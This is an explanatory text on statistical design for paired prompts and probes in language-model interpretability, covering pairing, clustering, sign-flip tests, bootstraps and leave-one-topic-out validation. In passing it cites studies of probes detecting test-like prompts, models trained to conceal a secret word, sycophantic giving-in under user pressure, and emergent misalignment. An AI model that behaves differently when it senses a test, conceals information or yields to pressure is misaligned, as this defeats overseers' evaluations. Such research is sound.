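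Minimal pairs give the tightest control over topic, length and format, but the difference between the two activations also contains the changed words themselves. One experiment in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) added an irrelevant sentence containing a colour word to arithmetic problems and varied only the colour. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the colour with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so choosing a later token doesn't get rid of the changed word. If the same word marks the condition in every pair, such as "urgent", the direction may represent that word and little else. Minimal pairs also suit some conditions better than others, because changing one word can make a statement false but rarely produces a convincing lie or a believable cry for help.

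A researcher can build a pair by rewriting a real prompt to fit the other condition. The original keeps the vocabulary, omissions and odd phrasing of real users, and the rewrite can change as much as the condition requires. But if all the originals are in one condition and all the rewrites in the other, any habit of the rewriter also differs between conditions. Devbunova's first rewrites of chat requests, for example, sometimes included an answer added by the rewriting model. A probe for test-like prompts labelled 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers and 94 to 95% afterwards, so the answers had masked an effect of format. Researchers could separate rewriting from condition by having the model rewrite both members of each pair, or by rewriting some prompts from urgent to routine and others from routine to urgent.

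In a full crossing, the researcher lists topics and conditions and has new texts written for every combination, or cell. This works for any number of conditions, and all the texts come from the same process, so no condition consists only of originals. Texts in different cells are not matched one to one, and their wording varies freely, which adds noise. Researchers usually address this by writing several texts per cell and comparing the cell averages within each topic. A full crossing also includes some unnatural combinations, such as a routine message about a house fire.

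### Why the average difference equals the difference in averages

Suppose there are n complete pairs. Let aᵢ be the score of the urgent prompt in pair i and bᵢ the score of the routine one. Then:

mean(a) − mean(b) = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n = [(a₁ − b₁) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)]/n

The difference between the two means equals the mean of the within-pair differences. This also holds for whole activations, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note for matched pairs with equal weights. A researcher who computes a difference-in-means direction from complete pairs therefore gets the same direction whether or not they use the pair identifiers. Balancing topics across the prompts removes the bias, and subtracting within pairs does not reduce it further.

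The pairs do matter for the error bars. Under the score equation, both members of a pair contain the same μ and αₜ, so subtracting leaves:

aᵢ − bᵢ = δ + γₜ + (noise in aᵢ − noise in bᵢ)

The topic baselines therefore no longer add to the noise, as an example with one pair on each of four topics shows:

| Topic | Urgent | Routine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Travel | 6 | 4 | 2 |
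| Cooking | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gardening | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both calculations estimate the effect as 1. Because the scores within each condition range so widely, the usual formula for two independent groups gives this estimate a standard error of 2.24, which is too large to distinguish the effect from noise. The standard error calculated from the four differences is 0.41, so the effect is more than twice its standard error.

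If a pair is incomplete, the difference between the condition means no longer equals the average difference within pairs. For example, if the routine gardening prompt fails the blind check but its urgent partner stays in the data, the routine mean rises from 4 to 5 and the difference between the means falls from 1 to 0. The average difference within the three complete pairs is 1.33. The bias from unequal topic shares has returned because gardening, which has the lowest baseline, now counts in only one condition.

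A probe can fail to detect information in the activations if its training ignores the pairs. Merin turned 77 arithmetic questions into families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. Probes were trained to identify that digit from the activation at the prompt's last token, then tested on kinds of question not seen in training, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10. Probes trained on the raw activations scored between 0.12 and 0.27. Merin then subtracted each family's mean activation from its ten members, which removes everything they share, and trained the same kind of probe on the remainders. Accuracy averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the four models tested, and 0.92 or higher in the fourth.

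More data did not close the gap. With 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 0.52. The improved score depends on subtracting a family's mean, which requires all ten variants of a question, but a model in use is given only one. Merin's result shows that the digit is present in the activation, but not whether anyone could read it from a single new prompt.

### CG-Probes: pairs from a hospital's search logs

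In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) applied the rewriting method to messages from cancer patients. They wanted to flag dangerous queries to a hospital's AI assistant using little compute. With oncologists, they defined two scales of urgency, each graded from 0 to 2. Medical urgency runs from no urgent physical problem ("I have a cough"), through symptoms that require a doctor, to emergencies such as a swollen face and trouble breathing. Psychological urgency runs from no expressed distress, through distress, to suicidal intent.

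The researchers used 79,658 Czech search queries from the website of a cancer centre. Topic and urgency are closely linked in such data. A cluster of queries about parking, for example, contains no emergencies. The researchers sorted the queries into 1,889 clusters with topic-modelling software, removed the irrelevant clusters, and set aside 861 for training and 134 for evaluation.

The logs contained too few real emergencies to train on, with only 28 queries at the top grade of medical urgency and two at the top grade of psychological urgency. The researchers kept all 30 for evaluation. For training, they had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite real queries at a higher grade of urgency. They gave it examples from the same topic cluster and told it to keep the same length and register. GPT-5.4-mini, a model from a different company, then graded each rewrite without being shown the intended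 grade. Its grade matched the intended one for 94% of the medical rewrites and 90% of the psychological ones, and the researchers discarded the rest.

The direction is the average difference between a grade-2 query and its grade-0 counterpart, over 427 grade-2 queries for medical urgency and 395 for psychological urgency. Not all of them had a grade-0 partner. If there was none, the researchers subtracted the average grade-0 query in the same cluster, and if that was missing too, the average of all grade-0 queries:

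| What they subtracted | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | What happens to the topic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query's own partner | 79% | 54% | cancels |
| The mean of its cluster | 21% | 41% | cancels, except for differences inside the cluster |
| The mean of all clusters | 0% | 5% | remains |

In the last row, the difference still includes the gap between the query's topic and the average topic. Because this row covers only 5% of the queries, it can add at most a twentieth of that gap to the direction. No topic-matched pairs existed for a third scale, which grades how sensitive the subject itself is.

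The vectors in this study come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search, rather than from a chosen layer of a chat model. The researchers scaled each vector to length one, which can multiply the topic's part by a slightly different number in each member of a pair. The cancellation is therefore approximate even for true pairs.

Řeháček and colleagues compared the probes' grades with those of two oncologists on 90 real queries, using quadratic weighted kappa. The probes scored 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, while the oncologists' agreement with each other was 0.78 and 0.96. The probes' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 90 queries to choose the best of 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction. Across the 13, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 for medical urgency and from 0.09 to 0.81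 for psychological urgency, so careful pairing evidently did not guarantee a useful direction in every model.

### A hundred topics crossed with 171 emotions

The largest crossed design so far comes from a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who wanted a vector for each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary stories about fear often include dark streets and hospitals, and stories about joy often include weddings, so the vectors could have picked up topic as well as emotion. The researchers therefore had Claude write 12 stories for every combination of the 171 emotions and 100 everyday premises, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a traveller whose flight is delayed. This makes 17,100 combinations and 205,200 stories.

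The original stories were not released. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set with the same topics, prompt and version of Claude, and recorded the activations of a different model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, on the new stories. Under the prompt, a story may not use the name of the emotion or its direct synonyms, so it has to show the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. Without that rule, the vector for "afraid" would partly represent the word "afraid".

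For each story, Hollowell averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion is usually clear. The vector for an emotion is then:

emotion vector = mean over its 1,200 stories − mean over all 205,200 stories

Both means give each of the 100 topics the same weight, so the topic baselines cancel, as they do with pairs. But the second mean uses the average emotion on the list as the reference point, and that average may not be neutral. Adding twenty kinds of fear to the list would shift every vector.

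Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand, ten for each of 30 randomly chosen emotions. In 298 of them the intended emotion was clear, and none broke the ban on naming it. One of the two failures was meant to show a perplexed character but showed a guilty one. Hollowell coded all the stories alone, and checking a story against its label is an easier test than naming the emotion without seeing the label.

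The replication recovered the main result, that the largest component of variation among the vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. This component accounts for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in the original study, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness is 0.72, compared with 0.81. Both studies first projected out the main components of activations on neutral text. Hollowell also tested the vectors on 723 documents from outside the story set. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same words, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two kinds of similarity. Subtracting each document's own average, which removes its topic, lowered the correlation only to 0.895.

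Crossing gives every emotion the same premises, but the finished stories can still differ in subject. For example, one of the 100 premises is a tenant who receives an eviction notice. To write a "blissful" story from it, the writer has to invent a happy reason for the eviction, such as a new house, so that story includes events that the "frightened" one lacks. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because people usually feel emotions about something. As a result, the emotion vectors may include typical causes of each emotion as well as the feeling.

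### Differences that remain after pairing

Pairing cancels only what the two members of a pair share. If one urgent prompt happens to mention a Tuesday and another a dog, the effects of these details largely cancel over many pairs, but if every urgent prompt is a little longer than its partner, the effect of length stays at full size. Writing ν (nu) for the combined effect of all such constant differences:

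mean difference = δ + average of γₜ + ν + noise that shrinks with more pairs

Adding more pairs of the same kind does not separate δ from ν. The messages about dentistry and baking at the start of this section match in topic and length, but both urgent messages report a mishap and both routine ones report that all is well. A direction computed from a thousand such pairs could be a direction for bad news instead of urgency. Adding pairs in which the urgent message is happy, such as a question about concert tickets that go on sale in two minutes, would reduce the overlap between urgency and bad news.

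Devbunova's experiment indicates how large ν can be. Devbunova trained two probes to detect whether a prompt is a test, one on the usual exam questions and chat requests, matched for length, and the other on a set that also included exam-style chat requests and conversational test items. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests, in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Usual training data | Balanced training data |
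|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe had learned the format. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it, so it was responding to the rigid layout rather than the register. Crossing purpose with format removed this dependence on layout. It is less certain that the second probe detects purpose, because Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four collections, which it may have learned to recognise. For instance, all the conversational test items are opening lines from a single dataset of dialogues.

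The writer can also be a constant difference. Hollowell's vectors describe emotion as Claude writes it. He cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the correlation between model activations and human ratings of arousal, or emotional intensity, depended on the set of stories, peaking at 0.17 to 0.21 with one set and 0.41 to 0.45 with another. Henry partly addresses this by using 14 writers, and leaving out any one of them did not change his results. However, all 14 are language models and may share habits that human writers lack.

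Řeháček and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, register or generation style could accumulate in their direction, and they tested for this with paraphrases. If the projection responded mainly to rewording, a paraphrase at the same grade should move it about as much as a change of grade. Changing the grade moved the projection 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase for medical urgency, and 6.2 times as much for psychological urgency. The projection moved the expected way in 94 to 99% of cases.

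This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any rewording would have the same effect. But a paraphrase still moved the medical score about 27% as much as a real change in urgency did. The check also cannot detect a writing pattern that appears only when the model writes about emergencies, such as short, breathless sentences, because a paraphrase of a calm query would not contain it.

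Real queries are a better test of whether a probe depends on a generator's style, since no model wrote them. The probe for medical urgency did about as well on real queries (0.65) as on synthetic ones (0.63), which would be surprising if it depended on that style. The evidence for psychological urgency is weaker. The log has only two real queries at the top grade, so the score of 0.81 on real queries reflects almost entirely how well the probe separates calm patients from distressed ones. The evidence that it can recognise suicidal intent comes from messages that a language model wrote.

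## Estimating and testing an effect from paired prompts

Complete pairs remove topic bias, but the size of the error bar still depends on the analysis. The simplest sound method reduces each topic to one number:

1. Score every prompt, for example by projecting its activation onto a direction fixed in advance.
2. Within each topic, average the scores in each condition.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the topic-level difference.
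4. Treat the topic-level differences as the data. Their mean estimates the effect, and their spread gives the standard error.

An experiment with 320 prompts on eight topics therefore has a sample size of eight. Using more prompts per topic still helps, because it makes each of the eight topic averages more precise.

### The variance of the estimate

Suppose there are T topics with m prompts per condition on each, and the noise in one score has variance σ² (sigma squared). As within a single pair, subtraction cancels μ and the topic baseline αₜ, which leaves:

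topic-level difference = δ + γₜ + (one noise average − the other)

Across topics, γₜ has variance τ² (tau squared). Each noise average has variance σ²/m, and the variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities are subtracted. One topic-level difference therefore has variance τ² + 2σ²/m, and the mean of T of them has:

variance of the estimate = (τ² + 2σ²/m) / T

More prompts per topic shrink only the second term, while more topics shrink both. The table shows three ways to divide 320 prompts among topics when τ² = 0.10 and σ² = 1.

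| Topics | Prompts per condition on each topic | τ² | 2σ²/m | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.158 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.115 |

To reach a standard error of 0.125 with only eight topics, the researcher would need 80 prompts per condition on each topic, or 1,280 in all. No number of prompts on eight topics would bring it below 0.112. If the effect were the same on every topic (τ² = 0), all three designs would have the same standard error, 0.112. The last design has only one pair per topic, so the researcher can't tell variation in the effect across topics from noise.

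Miller gives the same advice about asking a model each question several times. Repeats help until the noise in a question's average score is small compared with the variation between questions. In his example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the benchmark score by a third, but even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two thirds.

### A worked example with eight topics

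The scores below are averages over 20 prompts each, with noise of variance 1. The topic baselines have a standard deviation of about 3.

| Topic | Urgent | Routine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Travel | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Dentistry | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Baking | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Banking | 7.7 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Gardening | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Plumbing | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
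| School | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 6.06 | 5.50 | 0.56 |

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.393. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 0.139, and dividing the mean by the standard error gives t = 4.05. The t-test has one fewer degree of freedom than there are topics, so 7 here. The threshold at the 5% level is 2.36, so the effect is significant, with p of about 0.005. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.89. This interval describes the average effect over topics like these, and the effect on any one new topic is less certain.

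An unpaired test on the same numbers finds nothing. It treats the urgent and routine columns as two independent groups of eight, which gives a standard error of 1.50 and t = 0.37. Treating all 320 prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.33 and t = 1.7, which is also not significant. Miller's formula for the gain from pairing explains the difference:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × (covariance of the two columns) / (number of topics)

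The columns have a correlation of 0.99 because topics that score high in one condition also score high in the other. Subtracting the covariance term removes 99% of the unpaired variance.

### The sign-flip test

The t-test assumes that the topic-level differences are roughly normal, which eight numbers are too few to verify. The sign-flip test makes the weaker assumption that, if urgency has no effect, a topic that produced +0.9 could just as easily have produced −0.9. The researcher can therefore list every combination of signs and count how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one.

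Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs. The observed differences add up to 4.5, and only the combination with all eight positive has a larger total, 4.7. Reversing every sign in these two combinations gives totals of −4.5 and −4.7, so four combinations are at least as extreme as the data, and p = 4/256 = 0.016. This is higher than the t-test's 0.005, but it doesn't rely on the differences being normally distributed.

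With few topics, the test has too few combinations of signs to produce a small p-value. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵀ, which occurs when all T differences have the same sign. With five topics, this minimum is 2/32 = 0.063, so the test cannot reach p < 0.05, however large and consistent the effect is. The minimum is 0.031 with six topics and 0.008 with eight.

With many topics, a full list becomes impractical and the researcher draws signs at random instead. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on how narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, does this with 10,000 draws:

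p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme as the data) / (10,000 + 1)

Without the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator, a strong effect that no draw matched would have p = 0, which a finite number of draws can't justify. When there are few distinct rearrangements, the paper relies on an effect-size threshold set in advance and uses the test only as support.

Sign flips are better justified in a field trial that randomly chooses which of two villages gets a treatment. Whether a prompt is urgent is not randomly assigned, so the test depends on the differences being distributed symmetrically around zero when there is no average effect. The symmetry need only be approximate, and *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, gives conditions under which they remain roughly valid when symmetry holds only in the limit of large samples. Averaging over many prompts helps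 because the average of many skewed noise terms is close to symmetric.

But averaging over prompts does not make γₜ symmetric. Suppose urgency raises the score by 0.9 on one topic in ten and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, so that its average effect is zero, and suppose noise is negligible. A random sample of eight topics includes none of the rare topics 43% of the time. All eight differences are then −0.1, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.008 even though the average effect is zero. The t-test fails in the same way. Preventing this error requires more topics or knowledge of which topics are unusual.

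### The cluster bootstrap

To apply the cluster bootstrap to the example, the researcher draws eight times at random from the eight topics, with replacement, so some topics can occur more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the mean difference for the drawn topics, repeats both steps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For a simple mean, a formula gives the spread of the bootstrap results without resampling. The spread is 0.130, compared with 0.139 for the topic-level standard error. Their ratio is √(7/8), because the bootstrap effectively divides by the number of topics, while the usual formula divides by one less. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences is also 0.130 on these data. The bootstrap interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, about a fifth narrower than the t interval, because it doesn't account for the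 uncertainty in estimating the spread from only eight topics. With 50 topics, the two intervals would be nearly the same. Qiu's bootstrap intervals from ten templates were also too narrow.

The bootstrap is most useful for quantities that have no simple standard error, such as an AUROC or the cosine between two directions. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, used it to study whether stored facts about a user change a model's reasoning on questions where those facts are irrelevant. Each question occurred many times, once with no stored facts and again with different ones. Their measure of the effect was a ratio:

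(average change with user facts − average change with meaningless filler) / standard deviation with filler

All three parts are estimates. Fang and colleagues resampled whole questions 10,000 times and recomputed the filler's mean and standard deviation each time, so that the interval accounted for the uncertainty in both.

For regressions, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) prefer a different version, the wild cluster bootstrap, in their guide for economists, *Cluster-Robust Inference*. It keeps every cluster in every sample and randomly flips the signs of each cluster's residuals, the gaps between the data and what the regression predicts if there is no effect. For a mean of topic-level differences, these are the same flips as in the sign-flip test, so five topics again allow only 32 combinations. A variant by Webb multiplies each cluster's residuals by one of six values instead of two,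 which raises the number of combinations to 7,776. This removes the coarseness caused by having so few combinations, but the result is no longer exact.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model fits the score equation to all the prompts at once. It estimates the average effect δ as a fixed number and treats the topic terms as random draws from a normal distribution. The term αₜ is called a random intercept, because it shifts all scores on a topic, and γₜ is called a random slope, because it changes the effect of the condition. In R, the usual software for these models, the formula is:

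score ~ condition + (1 + condition | topic)

If every topic has the same number of prompts in each condition and the estimated variance of the slopes is above zero, this model gives the same estimate and standard error as the topic-level differences. In the example, it would also give 0.56 and 0.139. The model is more useful when a study has several conditions or groupings, or when the numbers of prompts are unequal, because it then gives more weight to topics with more prompts. If the prompts come in pairs, the formula also needs a random intercept for each pair.

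*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows the effect of omitting the intercept for each pair. It compares six language models that all answered the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, so each question corresponds to a pair and each subject to a topic. With a random intercept for subject alone, the standard error of the difference between two language models was 0.0157, close to the error for unpaired data. Adding an intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test.

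Mandujano Reyes's model has no random slopes, so it assumes that the gap between two language models is the same in every subject. He presents it as a generalisation of Miller's clustered standard error for differences, but the two match only if the differences don't cluster by subject. A random intercept for subject shifts both models' scores by the same amount, so it cancels when the scores are subtracted. The model would need a random slope to let the gap vary between subjects such as law and physics.

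Leaving out the random slopes can produce false positives. With eight topics, 20 prompts per condition in each topic, τ² = 0.10 and σ² = 1, a model with only random intercepts would give a standard error of about 0.11 instead of the true 0.158. Barr and colleagues recommend including random slopes for this reason. Fang and colleagues use only a random intercept for each question, as do Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) in *Talked Out of the Truth*, which measures how often models that reason about images give in to a user's wrong answer under five kinds of pressure. Both groups also ran a cluster bootstrap over questions, which allows the effect to vary between questions, so their bootstrap intervals are more trustworthy than the standard errors from their regressions.

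To account for wording, Islam and colleagues also wrote three more paraphrases of each kind of pressure and let each paraphrase have its own effect in the statistical model. The spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of one kind. The kind of pressure therefore mattered more than the exact sentence, but the ranking of the weaker kinds was not reliable.

When software fits random slopes to few topics, it can estimate a variance as exactly zero, which is called a singular fit. Mandujano Reyes got a singular fit in simulated data with weak clustering, where the model silently reduced to an ordinary regression and showed no clustering. With the values above, the estimated slope variance would be zero in about one study in six, although the true value is 0.10. The model would then treat the prompts as independent after removing the baselines. Researchers who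 use these models should report the estimated variances and, when the design is balanced, compare the result with that of the simple test.

### Clustering by pair or by topic

When a topic has 20 pairs, it is tempting to treat the 160 pair differences from eight topics as the data. Each difference is free of the topic baseline, so the pairs may seem independent. But all 20 differences on a topic contain the same γₜ. With the same values as before, the pair-level formula gives:

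√((0.10 + 2) / 160) = 0.115

The true standard error is 0.158, so a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 16% of the time when there is no effect. Adding pairs on the same topics raises this rate, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one levels off at 0.112.

Economists face the same question when they give each school or village its own constant in a regression, which removes its baseline. This also removes the need to cluster only if whatever the members of a cluster share affects all of them equally. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, many believe that the constants alone are enough. In their example, a good teacher raises some pupils' marks more than others', and a constant for the classroom can't absorb that difference.

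Clustering by pair is right if the effect is the same on every topic, or if the researcher wants a conclusion only about the topics in the study. Otherwise, clustering by topic is safer. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two common rules, which are to use the coarsest practical level or the level with the largest standard error. They warn against using a significance test to choose the level, because the test sometimes misses real clustering in exactly the studies where the resulting error bars are too small.

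One can also cluster too finely within a topic. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) studied field experiments that match villages in pairs and treat one village in each pair. Economists usually include a constant for each pair and then cluster by village. The equivalent for prompts would be to make the 20 urgent medical prompts one cluster and the 20 routine ones another.

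When both halves of each pair have the same number of observations, clustering by half gives exactly half the variance that clustering by the whole pair gives. After the pair's constant is removed, each half contributes half of that pair's deviation from the average effect. Clustering by pair adds the two contributions before squaring, which gives (½ + ½)² = 1 times the squared deviation. Clustering by half squares each contribution first, which gives (½)² + (½)² = ½. In the eight-topic example, clustering by half would reduce the standard error from 0.139 to 0.098 and raise t from 4.05 to 5.73. If there is no effect, a 5% test using the smaller standard error falsely detects one 16.5% of the time in large samples.

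The halving follows from algebra alone, so it applies to prompts even though nobody assigns their conditions at random. When each half of a pair has only one observation, the standard correction in most software doubles the variance, which cancels the halving.

De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found nine paired experiments in economics. The original analyses of eight clustered standard errors by village or a similar unit, and none clustered by pair. In 372 regressions with a separate constant for each pair, the original analyses found 162 significant effects, of which an estimated 109 would remain after clustering by pair. The researchers had data for 240 of these regressions, in which the number of significant effects fell from 110 to 74. They estimated the change in the other 132 from the average change in those 240.

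They also ran simulations on data from 81 pairs of Moroccan villages, assigning a fictitious treatment at random. With a constant for each pair, clustering by village produced false positives 17% of the time, compared with 5% for clustering by pair. Without the constants, clustering by village was too conservative, producing false positives only 1.3% of the time, because it counted the differences between pairs as noise.

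### Studies with few topics

In those simulations, clustering by pair still worked fairly well with 20 pairs, giving false positives 5.8% of the time. With fewer pairs, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found too many false positives, and they suggest randomization tests such as the sign-flip test. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum number of clusters, including the 50 that some economists use. They report that clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters and unreliable with 200 or more.

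Part of the problem is the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which comes from the normal distribution and is correct only when there are many topics. If the differences are normal, this threshold gives false positives about 9% of the time with eight topics and about 12% with five. Using the t distribution corrects for this. With five topics, a t-test can also give p below 0.05, which the sign-flip test can't, but that result depends entirely on the assumption of normality.

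Clusters of unequal size cause more trouble. MacKinnon and colleagues give the example of studies of company law that cluster by US state, although about half of all incorporated companies are in Delaware. In simulations with half the data in one cluster, the false-positive rate approached 50%. A researcher who sorts real chat requests by topic could easily end up with one huge topic, such as programming. Averaging within topics first prevents the largest topic from dominating, but it also changes what the study estimates, because a rare topic then counts as much as a common one.

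MacKinnon and colleagues recommend recomputing the estimate leaving out one cluster at a time. In the eight-topic example, the effect ranges from 0.49 without dentistry to 0.66 without gardening, so no single topic is responsible for the result. These eight estimates also give a jackknife standard error, which for a simple mean equals the topic-level standard error.

### Choosing the direction and the layer

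All these tests assume that the researcher fixed the direction before looking at the scores. If the direction is the difference in means from the same prompts, the projected difference equals the length of that vector, which can't be negative. Any noise in the activations therefore appears as a positive effect.

The error can be large. Suppose urgency has no effect, and an activation has 4,096 components, each with independent noise of variance 1. With eight topics and 20 prompts per condition for each topic, the difference between the mean activations has an expected squared length of 4,096 × 2/160 = 51.2. The projected difference is therefore about 7.2, although the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1. All eight topic-level differences are close to 7, and the sign-flip test gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.008. Components of real activations are correlated, which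 changes the size of the error but not its sign.

The simplest remedy is to compute the direction from one set of topics and test it on another. Alternatively, the researcher can make the choice of direction part of the test by applying each sign flip to a topic's whole difference vector and recomputing the direction and the scores every time. Chance differences of about 7 then appear in the comparison distribution as well as in the data.

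The choice of layer raises a similar problem. If a model has 32 layers and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower. Mandujano Reyes measured the effect of such overlap in a different setting by comparing four equally good language models in pairs. His six overlapping tests gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

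The significance threshold corrected for testing 32 layers is 0.0016. A sign-flip test with eight topics can't produce a p-value below 0.008, so no result could pass; the study would need at least 11 topics. A better option is to flip each topic's sign in all layers together and record the largest t value across layers for every combination of signs. The researcher then compares the largest t value in the original data with these recorded values. This accounts for both the number of layers and their similarity, and eight topics can be enough to reach significance.

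### A replication on Gemma 3

Plotting the wrong quantity can hide an effect that pairing would reveal. In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic reported that Claude models have some control over their internal states. A model had to write a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated concept, such as aquariums, or not thinking about it. The model represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it.

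A 2026 replication used Google's Gemma 3 27B with the same 50 concepts and 50 sentences. It measured the cosine similarity between a vector for the concept and the model's activations as the model wrote the sentence. It added a third condition in which the prompt never mentioned the concept.

The first plots showed the average cosine in each condition, with shaded bands one standard deviation wide. The bands overlapped almost completely and were much wider than the difference between conditions. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, which doesn't shrink as the data grow. Most of this variation came from differences between concepts and between sentences, and every condition used the same concepts and sentences. The replication then subtracted the cosine in the no-mention condition from the cosine in each of the others, for the same concept and sentence. This made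 the effect of the instruction to think about the concept clear. The effect rose from about layer 30 of 62 and levelled off above layer 40. With the instruction not to think about the concept, the cosine was barely above the no-mention level.

The plot of paired differences still uses standard deviations, now across the 50 concepts. Dividing them by √50, or about 7, would give standard errors for the average across concepts. This treats concepts as the clusters, but each sentence also occurs with all 50 concepts, which share one no-mention response for that sentence. For such data, MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering, which adds the variances from clustering by concept and by sentence and subtracts the part counted twice.

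The replication also had to drop pairs in which Gemma changed the sentence. This happened in 712 of the 2,500 responses under the instruction to think about the concept, usually because Gemma worked the concept into the sentence, and in only four responses under the opposite instruction. Removing both members of each affected pair kept the comparison balanced and left 1,784 pairs. The concept was probably strongest in the dropped pairs, so the remaining ones may understate the effect.

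Some of the replication's analysis choices were made after seeing the data. The main plots for single sentences use layer 41, partly because the effect was close to its strongest there and partly because that layer matches the relative depth in Lindsey's study. The plots also use the one of two tested methods for computing concept vectors that generally gave larger effects. Both methods gave effects in the same direction, so the choice affects how large the effect is more than whether it appears. A separate measure supports the finding. For eight of the concepts, a second model translated the activations into text, and a third rated how clearly that text referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 54 when Gemma was told to think about the concept and 1 when it was told not to.

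## Training and testing probes across topics

Like a difference-in-means direction, a probe fits some of the noise in its training prompts, and with fewer prompts than dimensions it can usually fit even random labels. The researcher therefore has to measure its accuracy on prompts kept out of training. With paired prompts on several topics, there are three ways to divide the data:

| Split | What a test prompt can share with a training prompt | Question the test accuracy answers |
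|---|---|---|
| By prompt | its pair and its topic | Can the probe label the other half of a pair it has already seen? |
| By pair | its topic | Can the probe label new pairs on familiar topics? |
| By topic | neither | Can the probe label prompts on new topics? |

A split by prompt is harmless when the prompts are unrelated, and it can be the right choice when the probe is meant to identify the groups. For example, one probe in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) identifies which speaker produced an utterance. It can only name speakers from its training data, so the paper treats its accuracy as a measure of recognition for known speakers only.

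A split by pair suits a probe that will only run on its training topics, such as an urgency alarm for a single hospital department. A general claim, such as that a model represents urgency, requires a split by topic, even when every topic contains both conditions in equal numbers. This balance prevents the probe from predicting the condition from the topic alone, but the probe can still learn a separate cue for each topic, such as pain for medical messages and leaks for plumbing. New pairs on the same topics contain the same cues, so a split by pair doesn't reveal whether the probe relies on them.

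The same reasoning applies to any group of prompts with something in common. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), many trials use the same passage, so the main cross-validation keeps all trials with the same passage in one fold (part of the data). Activations can also be grouped by the model that produced them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of a language model to conceal a secret word, then trained probes to identify the word from the activations. The probes were almost perfect, but the training and test data included activations from the same copies. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore caution that the result doesn't show that a probe could identify the word from a new copy's activations.

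The test is also harder when the topics are further apart. Řeháček and colleagues assigned each cluster of patient queries to exactly one of the training, validation and test sets. The hundreds of clusters came from one cancer centre's website, so some probably cover similar topics, which makes a new cluster an easier test than a new field of medicine.

### The leave-one-topic-out procedure

With few topics, setting aside several for testing wastes data. The usual solution is to hold out one topic at a time:

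1. Set aside all prompts on one topic.
2. Using only the remaining topics, choose the layer and any other settings. To do this, hold out each remaining topic in turn, train a probe at every layer, and pick the layer with the best average score on the topics held out in this inner loop.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each component of the activation over the remaining topics, and use these numbers to scale all the activations, including those of the topic set aside in step 1.
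4. Train one probe on the remaining topics at the chosen layer, and score the topic from step 1 once.
5. Repeat for every topic.

With eight topics and 32 layers, step 2 requires 8 × 7 × 32 = 1,792 small probes, which takes little compute once the activations are stored.

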